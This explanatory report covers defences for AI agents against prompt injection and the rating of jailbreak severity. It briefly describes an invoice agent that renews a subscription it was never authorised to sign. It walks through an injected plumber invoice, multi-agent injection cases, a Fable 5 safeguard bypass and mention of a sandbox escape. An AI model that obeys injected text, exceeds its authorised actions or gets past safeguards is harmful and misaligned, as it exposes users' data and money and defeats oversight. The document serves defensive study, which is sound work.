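In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies not to rely on detecting attacks, and to limit tools and actions in ways that nothing in the model's context can override. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a detection filter called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter stopped every prompt injection in a fixed set, but attacks that AutoDojo generated still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

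### Controls outside the model

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, distinguishes what an agent can reach from its "blast radius", the harm it could still do after the controls have worked. Suppose an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies, and a person must approve each reply. The agent can't send a harmful reply by itself, but it has read the records and might disclose them another way.

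Credentials can be limited in time as well as scope. In the arrangement OpenAI describes, the company's systems create a token for each task and exchange it for short-lived credentials that work for one resource and one kind of action. A separate service holds any long-lived passwords, so they never enter the model's context and the model can't reveal them. This arrangement might have helped the AI vendor whose keys the criminal behind GTG-50020 obtained from its evaluation system.

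The system that holds the money or data should check each request itself before acting. A payment service can enforce a spending limit, and a code repository can reject a change that disables a security test. Such checks help against the confused deputy problem only if they cover the task as well as the agent's identity, because a hijacked assistant still has valid credentials. OpenAI also recommends a second AI model to flag doubtful cases, but never as the only protection against something that must not happen.

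A sandbox limits which files, programs and machines the agent's code can touch, although the Hugging Face incident showed that models can escape from one.

Limits on outgoing traffic are meant to prevent data theft. They have to cover web requests as well as email, because a web address can contain data. An assistant that loads an image from such an address may send a secret to whoever runs the site. According to the Forum, OpenAI stops its agents from automatically opening addresses that aren't already publicly indexed. An address made up to carry one person's secret wouldn't be in a public index.

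Logs let people find out what an agent did and who authorised it. They are most useful when someone can still stop or reverse the damage. OpenAI points out that stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate jobs, because a token already issued to another service may keep working after the agent stops, and revoking a credential doesn't halt work already in progress.

These controls mainly protect users when a stranger hijacks their assistant. They do much less to stop a user who jailbreaks their own agent, because that user usually decides what the agent can access. An employer can restrict an employee's agent, but nobody imposed such limits on the attackers who ran Claude Code on their own computers.

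### The same attack with broad and narrow permissions

Suppose the household's owner asks the assistant to find and pay a bill from a plumber they haven't used before. Someone has broken into the plumber's email account and sent an invoice for $180 that contains a prompt injection. The injection works, and the model tries to do everything the attacker wants.

An assistant with broad permissions has full access to the owner's mail, camera and bank account. If permissions are narrow, the harness sets limits based on the owner's request before the model reads any mail. For this task, the assistant gets read-only access to the plumber's messages from the last 14 days. It can pay up to $250, and the owner has to approve any new payee.

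| What the model tries to do | Broad permissions | Narrow permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Search all mail for passwords and bank statements | The search returns them | The mail server rejects the search |
| Email the results to the stranger | The message goes out in the owner's name | The harness has no sending tool for this task |
| Photograph the living room | The picture enters the conversation, and the model can email it | The harness has no camera tool for this task |
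| Pay $4,000 to the stranger | The money leaves the account | The payment service rejects the amount |
| Delete the invoice | The owner loses the evidence | The mail server rejects the deletion |
| Pay $180 to the stranger as "plumber's bill" | The money leaves the account | The owner sees the amount and account number, and loses $180 if they approve |

The model behaves equally badly in both cases, but the most the owner can lose falls from savings, passwords and privacy to $180. The last payment gets through because it looks exactly like what the owner asked for. To catch it, the owner would have to check the account number against another source, such as by calling the plumber.

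The narrow version also needs software that can turn a request into suitable limits. Someone has to write those limits, or a model has to propose them before it reads the invoice.

### Combinations to avoid

A simpler approach is to forbid dangerous combinations of abilities. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs the untrusted content to deliver instructions and the external channel to collect the data. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft, even if the model would follow the attacker's instructions.

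A single tool can combine all three. A connector for GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, could read public comments that anyone can write, open private code and publish changes. Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot, in which researchers had demonstrated data theft. The vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the way data got out. They can't do this for people who assemble their own agents from different companies' tools, so Willison advises those users to avoid the combination altogether.

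This warning covers theft of data, but an attacker may prefer to make a payment or delete a file. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore broadens the third item. Under Meta's rule, an agent working without supervision may have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

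If a task requires an agent to process untrusted input, access private data and communicate externally, it needs human supervision or another reliable check. An email assistant could avoid combining all three by reading only messages from trusted senders, by working without private data, or by sending new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has approved the draft. An agent's capabilities can also change during a task. For example, it could browse the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

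The rule is easy to apply, but its categories are coarse. In the plumber example, a filter that accepts only trusted senders might have let the hostile invoice through, since it came from the plumber's real account. An agent without access to private data can still post spam. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address spam, mistakes by the agent or help for attackers. It presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

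### How CaMeL separates plans from data

An assistant that handles email usually needs all three properties. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which is designed to let such an assistant work without giving untrusted text any control over its plan.

CaMeL builds on an idea that Willison proposed in 2023. One language model has access to tools but never reads untrusted text, and another reads untrusted text but has no tools. For the plumber's bill, the first model would write something like this:

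```
mail = search_email("plumber invoice", days=14)
bill = quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", mail)
send_payment(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The system then works as follows:

1. The first model, called the privileged model, sees the owner's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes the complete plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
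3. When the program needs something from the email, the interpreter passes the text to the second model, called the quarantined model. This model returns an amount and an account number, which the privileged model never sees.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from an email keeps the email's label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with a security policy. It might allow payments to saved payees and ask the owner about any others.

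The invoice can't add a command to take a photograph, because the program was complete before anyone opened the invoice, but it can still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number. Willison acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that his original design had no defence against this. DeepMind's solution is the labels and policies in steps 4 and 5.

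CaMeL treats everything the user types as trusted, so it does nothing about jailbreaks, and hostile text that a user pastes into a request gets the user's authority. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this as one of three gaps in the design. The other two are manipulated output, such as a false summary, and side channels, in which an observer learns a secret indirectly, for example from how long the program takes.

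*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a related gap in the labelling. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a secret has a certain value. If the variable stays the same, that also reveals something about the secret, but CaMeL doesn't label the variable when the program skips the branch that would have changed it.

### CaMeL's benchmark results

The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tools with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals. CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" this benchmark. *AgentSys* (2026) confirms the security result with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time without a defence and never with CaMeL. But the model completed 63.5% of ordinary tasks without a defence and less than half as many with CaMeL. *AgentSys* presents a competing defence, so its developers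 had an interest in showing CaMeL's weaknesses.

CaMeL reduces task success less with more recent models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which one agent delegates work to several others. On 112 industrial tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points on the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A better planner can more often write a working program without seeing the data.

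The researchers measured security on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacks per model. They also tested multi-CaMeL, their extension of the design.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
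| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL gave GPT-5.5 no measurable benefit against these attacks because they had all failed without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection against new tool calls doesn't depend on anyone having seen the attack before. A company that uses a strong model has to decide whether this protection is worth completing fewer tasks.

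The few attacks that beat CaMeL exploited the boundary between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained a hostile instruction, and a coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the entire request as coming from its user and also emailed the records to an outsider. The calendar attack on Gemini had spread between agents in a similar way. Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. On the industrial tasks, this lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average and by 0.85 points on the two strongest models.

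### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

The AgentDojo benchmark suits defences that have the agent plan every step before it starts. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing something new. Real tasks often require such changes. For example, a shop's checkout page may tell the customer to log in first, and an agent that ignores every instruction on a web page will never complete the purchase.

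Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks in which the agent has to replan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. The researchers tested nine defences on GPT-4o and judged none of them good enough for real use. Some let too many attacks through. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan failed many legitimate tasks, and two filters reduced task success to almost zero because they couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones.

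CaMeL's poor result is probably due partly to GPT-4o's age. The rest comes from the design, because if untrusted text cannot change the agent's plan, the plan can't be adjusted to follow useful advice in that text. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers who accept this trade-off. They designed their patterns to prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

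Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues tried to recover some flexibility in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Their agent operates a computer through its screen, so the planner has to prepare for pop-ups, missing buttons and failed clicks before seeing the screen. A typical plan contains about 40 branches, compared with about 4 in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. With large commercial models, the agent kept at most 57% of the performance those models achieve without this protection.

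Attackers can still choose which branch of the plan the agent follows. If the plan includes closing a cookie notice, an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click on it and open a malicious website. Policies are little help here because a click has no fixed meaning, unlike a call to a payment function. Foerster and colleagues cross-checked the screen against the page's code and consulted a second model, but they also built attacks designed to get around each check.

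CaMeLoT, another successor, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the agent reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. CaMeLoT models every path the plan could take, searches for one that breaks the rule, and returns that path to the planner, which can then repair the plan. It deliberately handles loops cautiously, so it may block some safe plans.

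All of these successors are research systems, and companies have mostly adopted simpler controls. The Forum's examples include one-time permission to use a tool, directories of vetted tools, and a "logged out" mode in which the agent browses without the user's credentials.

### The cost of narrow permissions

Permission systems that don't fix the whole plan in advance can be much less disruptive. Progent, for example, checks each tool call against a policy. In the *AgentSys* tests, it reduced successful attacks from 30.7% to 7.2% and left performance on ordinary tasks almost unchanged, at 63.4%. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Progent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and human-written policies. The two papers used different models and policies, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the human-written policies.

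Handwritten rules become harder to get right as the number of tools grows. Progent lost much of its usefulness in the *AgentDyn* tests, which gave agents an average of 33 tools per task, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of assigning accurate permissions. Checking also takes time. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) measured running times of 1.2 times normal with Progent, 3.7 times with its own defence and 7.3 times with another defence, DRIFT.

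If an assistant keeps refusing legitimate work, people may switch to one with fewer restrictions. OpenAI and the Forum both warn that companies must balance security against usability, but neither measures how often users switch away from a restricted agent.

Vague requests make the problem worse. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user had specified everything and 66.7% when the user had left the most to the agent. A precise request gives the harness more to base its limits on and leaves fewer details for an attacker to supply, but many people want an assistant so that they don't have to spell everything out.

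### Approval fatigue

Most of these designs eventually ask a person to approve something. People who see too many requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose the household's assistant asks for permission 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, and one request is hostile. The owner has learned from thousands of harmless requests to say yes, and may approve the hostile one without reading it.

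CaMeL's developers list user fatigue among its limitations, and Meta says its Rule of Two can fail if, for example, a user blindly confirms a warning. The Forum warns that confirmations people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". These concerns are reasonable, but none of the three measures how often people approve harmful requests. Willison's evidence is a single case, which shows that even experts can be inattentive. The security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when he was jet-lagged.

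The obvious remedy is to request approval less often and give reviewers more information each time. If the assistant needed approval only for new payees, the owner might see two requests a month and have time to check each account number. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination instead of just the name of a familiar service. Software can also block clearly unsafe actions without requesting approval.

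Another remedy is to let a model decide when to stop an action. Willison noted that in 2026 Anthropic made Claude Code's auto mode, which works this way, the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This can spare users many approval requests, but safety again depends on a model's judgment. The approach is safer when fixed limits also apply to the actions the model allows.

### Permitted actions that do harm

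Even without an attacker, an agent's action can satisfy every rule and still be wrong. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that detects that a software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can continue its work. The payment would go to a permitted vendor and is within the limit, but renewing the subscription means signing a contract, which nobody authorised the agent to do.

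The assistants that marked an important email as read and the robot that blocked an exit also used permitted actions. A spending or speed limit catches unusually large harm, but these actions were harmful because of their purpose or setting.

Limits tied to the task help in some of these cases. Requiring the invoice agent to ask before doing anything other than paying approved invoices would stop the renewal. It wouldn't stop the $180 payment to the false plumber, because making that payment is the agent's task. In that case, the owner needs independent information about the payee and, if the agent has already paid, a quick way to reverse the payment.

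Runtime rules can limit damage even if the model attempts just as many forbidden calls, as in Cartagena and Teixeira's tests. Someone still has to read the logs, because repeated blocked attempts may be the first sign that an attacker has taken over the agent.

### Official guidance

Industry bodies and security agencies have started to publish advice on agents. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, released a *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, OWASP considers prompt injection the most significant risk for such systems. Its separate list for language models includes "excessive agency", and OpenAI refers to both lists in its guide.

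Also in December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt Injection Is Not SQL Injection (It May Be Worse)*. Programmers prevent SQL injection by having the database keep instructions separate from data, but designs such as CaMeL have to separate them outside the language model.

The Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting models to tools, lets users restrict an agent's access to particular tools. The Forum, citing May 2026 advice from the US National Security Agency, cautions that this protection depends on how carefully each developer implements it.

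The Forum's own June 2026 brief divides responsibility among model developers, the companies that deploy agents, tool providers and users. It recommends that deployers use sandboxes, least privilege, monitoring and, where appropriate, audit logs, and that high-stakes or irreversible actions require confirmation. It contains no test results and leaves several practical questions open, including how to grant permissions only when a task needs them and revoke them afterwards without breaking recurring jobs, such as a daily calendar update.

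How to establish an agent's identity is also an open question. Common login standards such as OAuth 2.0 are designed for predictable software acting for one known party, but an agent may choose its own steps and pass work to other agents. OpenAI's guide cites a proposal for authenticating agents, but as of August 2026 it was an individual draft that no standards body had adopted.

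## How serious a jailbreak is, and who decides

Some jailbreaks need an urgent fix and others hardly matter, but until 2026 AI developers had no agreed way to tell them apart. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the severity of one jailbreak, and all Claude Fable 5 users lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strict cyber safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Within days, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing.

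According to David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, the administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A source told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic had argued the jailbreak was simple and other available models could achieve the same result. Officials replied that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

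Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

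On 26 June, the department restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

### What the bypass showed

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to the security expert Katie Moussouris, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

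Moussouris calls this normal defensive work. Programmers need to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and she argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. More than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the controls, according to Techzine. In an open letter quoted in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that models of this class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read the report, so the letter is weaker evidence about the bypass than her own account.

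Anthropic's description of the bypass changed slightly. On 12 June it mentioned a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it acknowledged that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. This may have been one of the test scripts Moussouris described, since scripts that check a repair often try to trigger the original flaw. Anthropic reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find the same flaws.

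The administration was worried about more than the flaws in the report. Sacks said the jailbreak defeated the guardrails that separated Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, which he considered a cyberweapon. An unnamed source told the news outlet Semafor that the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

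In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "was based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he referred questions about the analysis to CAISI, the government centre that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

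The public evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the reported results were nothing special, but it doesn't settle whether the same request could have produced something worse. Tests on known and planted flaws can show that Fable 5 would do work it was supposed to refuse, but they reveal little about whether it would find flaws that other models miss. Someone would have to try the technique on much harder code to find that out.

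Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, much as Moussouris had warned. The software sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's tests had shown could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. The fix therefore does little to keep those results from an attacker. It is worth the inconvenience only if the technique could also have given an attacker abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

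### Export controls on a chatbot

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, the department has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying export controls to an AI model, and to the service of providing access to it, as unprecedented.

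Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal problems. First, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. Second, US law treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable 5 users send prompts and get answers without seeing the model's weights or source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

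The government's best reply may be distillation, which means training a new model on an existing one's answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese companies do this. However, the export rules don't treat releasing a compiled program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The essay argues that the mere possibility of distillation shouldn't count as a release either. A lawsuit filed on 23 June also challenged the idea that access to a model amounts to a release.

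Kessler said that such letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He pointed to an executive order of 2 June as the current framework for new models. The order tells agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Kessler added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part, which puts pressure on them to join.

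Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that requires a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It also objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them. That objection is persuasive as long as officials cannot tell a narrow jailbreak from a dangerous one.

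### Two ways to rate a jailbreak

In July 2026, Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale it had worked on with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar scheme. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two strikingly similar. Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but nobody has confirmed that it helped write the Forum's scheme.

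Each scheme scores a jailbreak on four questions:

| Question | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0, scored 0 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain over existing tools? | Highest for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts | 0 for no gain, 3 if the model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| How many kinds of attack does it work for? | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability | 0 for one action or target, 3 for two or more unrelated kinds of attack |
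| How easily can someone turn it into an attack? | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with chatbots | 0 if an expert has to steer the model, 3 if a novice can get an automated attack |
| How easily can an attacker find the technique? | 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, highest if it is public | 0 if it requires great expense or special access, 3 if anyone can look it up |

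Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers may raise the level but can't lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if combining the jailbreak with another makes it more dangerous. But if the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

The Forum also gives the attacker's gain the most weight, using it as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Its final ratings run from low to critical. If a problem scores zero for gain, the developer should still handle it through its usual policies and conventional security ratings. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scheme before then.

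An older scheme shows what difference the first question makes. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* calculates a score out of 10 as follows:

*score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30S + 0.30Q)*

*V* is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, *M* is the share of tested models it affects, *S* is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and *Q* is the quality of the output. A jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95. The formula measures how widely a technique works and how good the answers are, but not whether an attacker could get the same answers elsewhere.

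### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that let attackers run their own code on affected servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. In Anthropic's hypothetical, someone jailbreaks a model at that time and uses it to find the flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it, so the attacker's gain would have been large. A new critical flaw in widely used software is also one of Anthropic's reasons for rating a jailbreak above its calculated level, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable.

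Suppose someone uses a jailbroken model to find Log4Shell today and gets the same output as in the earlier year. The flaw is now famous and every security scanner detects it, so the jailbreak adds nothing and the rating falls to CJS-0. The rating stays there even if the jailbreak is public, works on the first try and could be adapted to many other known flaws.

This scale is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, because blocking an answer that any scanner provides protects nobody. It also explains the Fable 5 dispute. If Anthropic's tests are right and the technique could do nothing more, the Amazon jailbreak would be CJS-0. Sacks was concerned with what the underlying model could do, but the scale counts that only if the jailbreak unlocks it.

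A jailbreak's rating can fall without the world becoming safer. Moussouris expected many open-weight and foreign models to match Mythos within months. If they do, the rating of a jailbreak that unlocks Fable 5's best cyber abilities could drop from critical to zero even as attackers become more capable. A rival model with weak guardrails can also lower the rating by making a dangerous ability easy to get. This is a realistic possibility, since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported hundreds of jailbreaks in the two weakest of the four models it tested. Ratings need a date because they measure how much a particular jailbreak adds to the danger that already exists.

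Someone also has to decide what belongs in the baseline. A free scanner clearly does, but it is less clear whether a jailbroken rival model or an attack service sold on the black market should count. Tom's Hardware gives overloading a website as an example of low gain under the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, because attackers can already buy this service or use a less guarded model. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had called the choice of baseline an open question. Two honest reviewers could still give the same jailbreak very different ratings if they compared it with different tools.

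### Where tools and permissions fit

Neither scheme separately scores what a deployed model can access, so tools affect the score only indirectly, through the effort an attack requires. An agent that can run code may carry out an attack that a text-only chatbot could only describe, so the same jailbreak could score higher on an agent. The Forum's top score for ease of deployment requires an automated result.

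Ratings of jailbreak severity largely leave out the model's permissions. Suppose a jailbreak makes a model search every file it can open for passwords. This achieves nothing on a chatbot with no files, but on a company's support agent it might expose the accounts of thousands of customers. A rating of the technique alone would not reflect this difference, which depends on choices made by whoever set up the agent.

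According to Kumari, Microsoft instead judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique. The two approaches suit different organisations. A developer has to compare jailbreaks that may affect millions of conversations and can't know what every customer has connected to the model. A hospital or bank knows what its own agent can access and needs to judge how much damage a bypass could do.

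CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws, lets an organisation adjust a flaw's general score to reflect its own systems. A similar adjustment for jailbreaks could raise the rating for an agent with payment access and lower it for one that can only read public pages.

Both schemes also cover only cyberattacks, not help with biological or chemical weapons. They fit ordinary fraud poorly too. Anthropic uses other safeguards, not its cyber classifiers, for scams without malware and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets. Many prompt injections need no hacking skill. An attacker who gets an assistant to hide an important email from its owner can do real harm without gaining any cyber capability that these scales measure.

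### Who grades and who gets told

A published scale makes it easier to check a developer's judgment, but the developer usually still grades the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that companies have a reason to underrate jailbreaks because they like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He reports that even with these contacts, companies dispute the severity of his team's findings and decide alone when to fix them. Companies may also avoid acknowledging a report for fear of lawsuits, since a written record could later help someone prove negligence.

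In the Fable 5 case, each side had information that outsiders couldn't check. Anthropic compared its own model with others and had an obvious interest in the result, while the government relied on an evaluation that Kessler did not describe in detail. A common scale would have let them argue in the same terms, but they would still have needed an independent party to run the technique on several models and measure the gain.

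Confidentiality agreements make outside checks harder. The weapons-related bounty programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI forbid participants from publishing their findings without permission, and Anthropic's rule applies even to jailbreaks it has already fixed. A researcher may not be allowed to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak before the company blocks it would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want the secrecy to end once the company has fixed the jailbreak or a set period has passed, with exceptions for warning governments and other affected developers.

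Secrecy can also affect the score. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, while one that is easy to find gets the maximum score. An easily found jailbreak that was reported privately fits both descriptions. If reviewers choose the lower score, a confidentiality agreement with the researcher makes the jailbreak look less severe, even though an attacker could find it independently.

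Google rejects public programmes for reporting jailbreaks because, it says, fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. Anthropic's experience partly supports them, since it built a classifier against the Amazon technique in less than three weeks, though this led to more false alarms.

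One proposal is for an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, inform every affected company and arrange publication. Software security has had something similar since 1988 in CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates fixes among vendors. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

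### What the law requires

The EU AI Act sets the clearest duty to test. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category aimed at the most capable models. These developers must carry out and document adversarial testing, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so a jailbreak that a researcher finds without harming anyone does not qualify.

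California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more emphasis on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including how they use outside testers. The law does not require particular jailbreak tests. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model, but a jailbreak by itself is not listed.

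A developer can prepare for both sets of rules together. METR (2025) published a sample safety plan based mainly on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and partly on SB 53. METR cautions that the sample may not fully comply with either one and does not believe it would reduce risks to an acceptable level.

The Amazon jailbreak probably would not have triggered a report under either law, because it exposed known and planted flaws in test code and apparently injured nobody. Both laws also place these duties on model developers. A business that connects a model to its payment system may create most of the danger, but these duties don't require it to test that connection or report a jailbreak.
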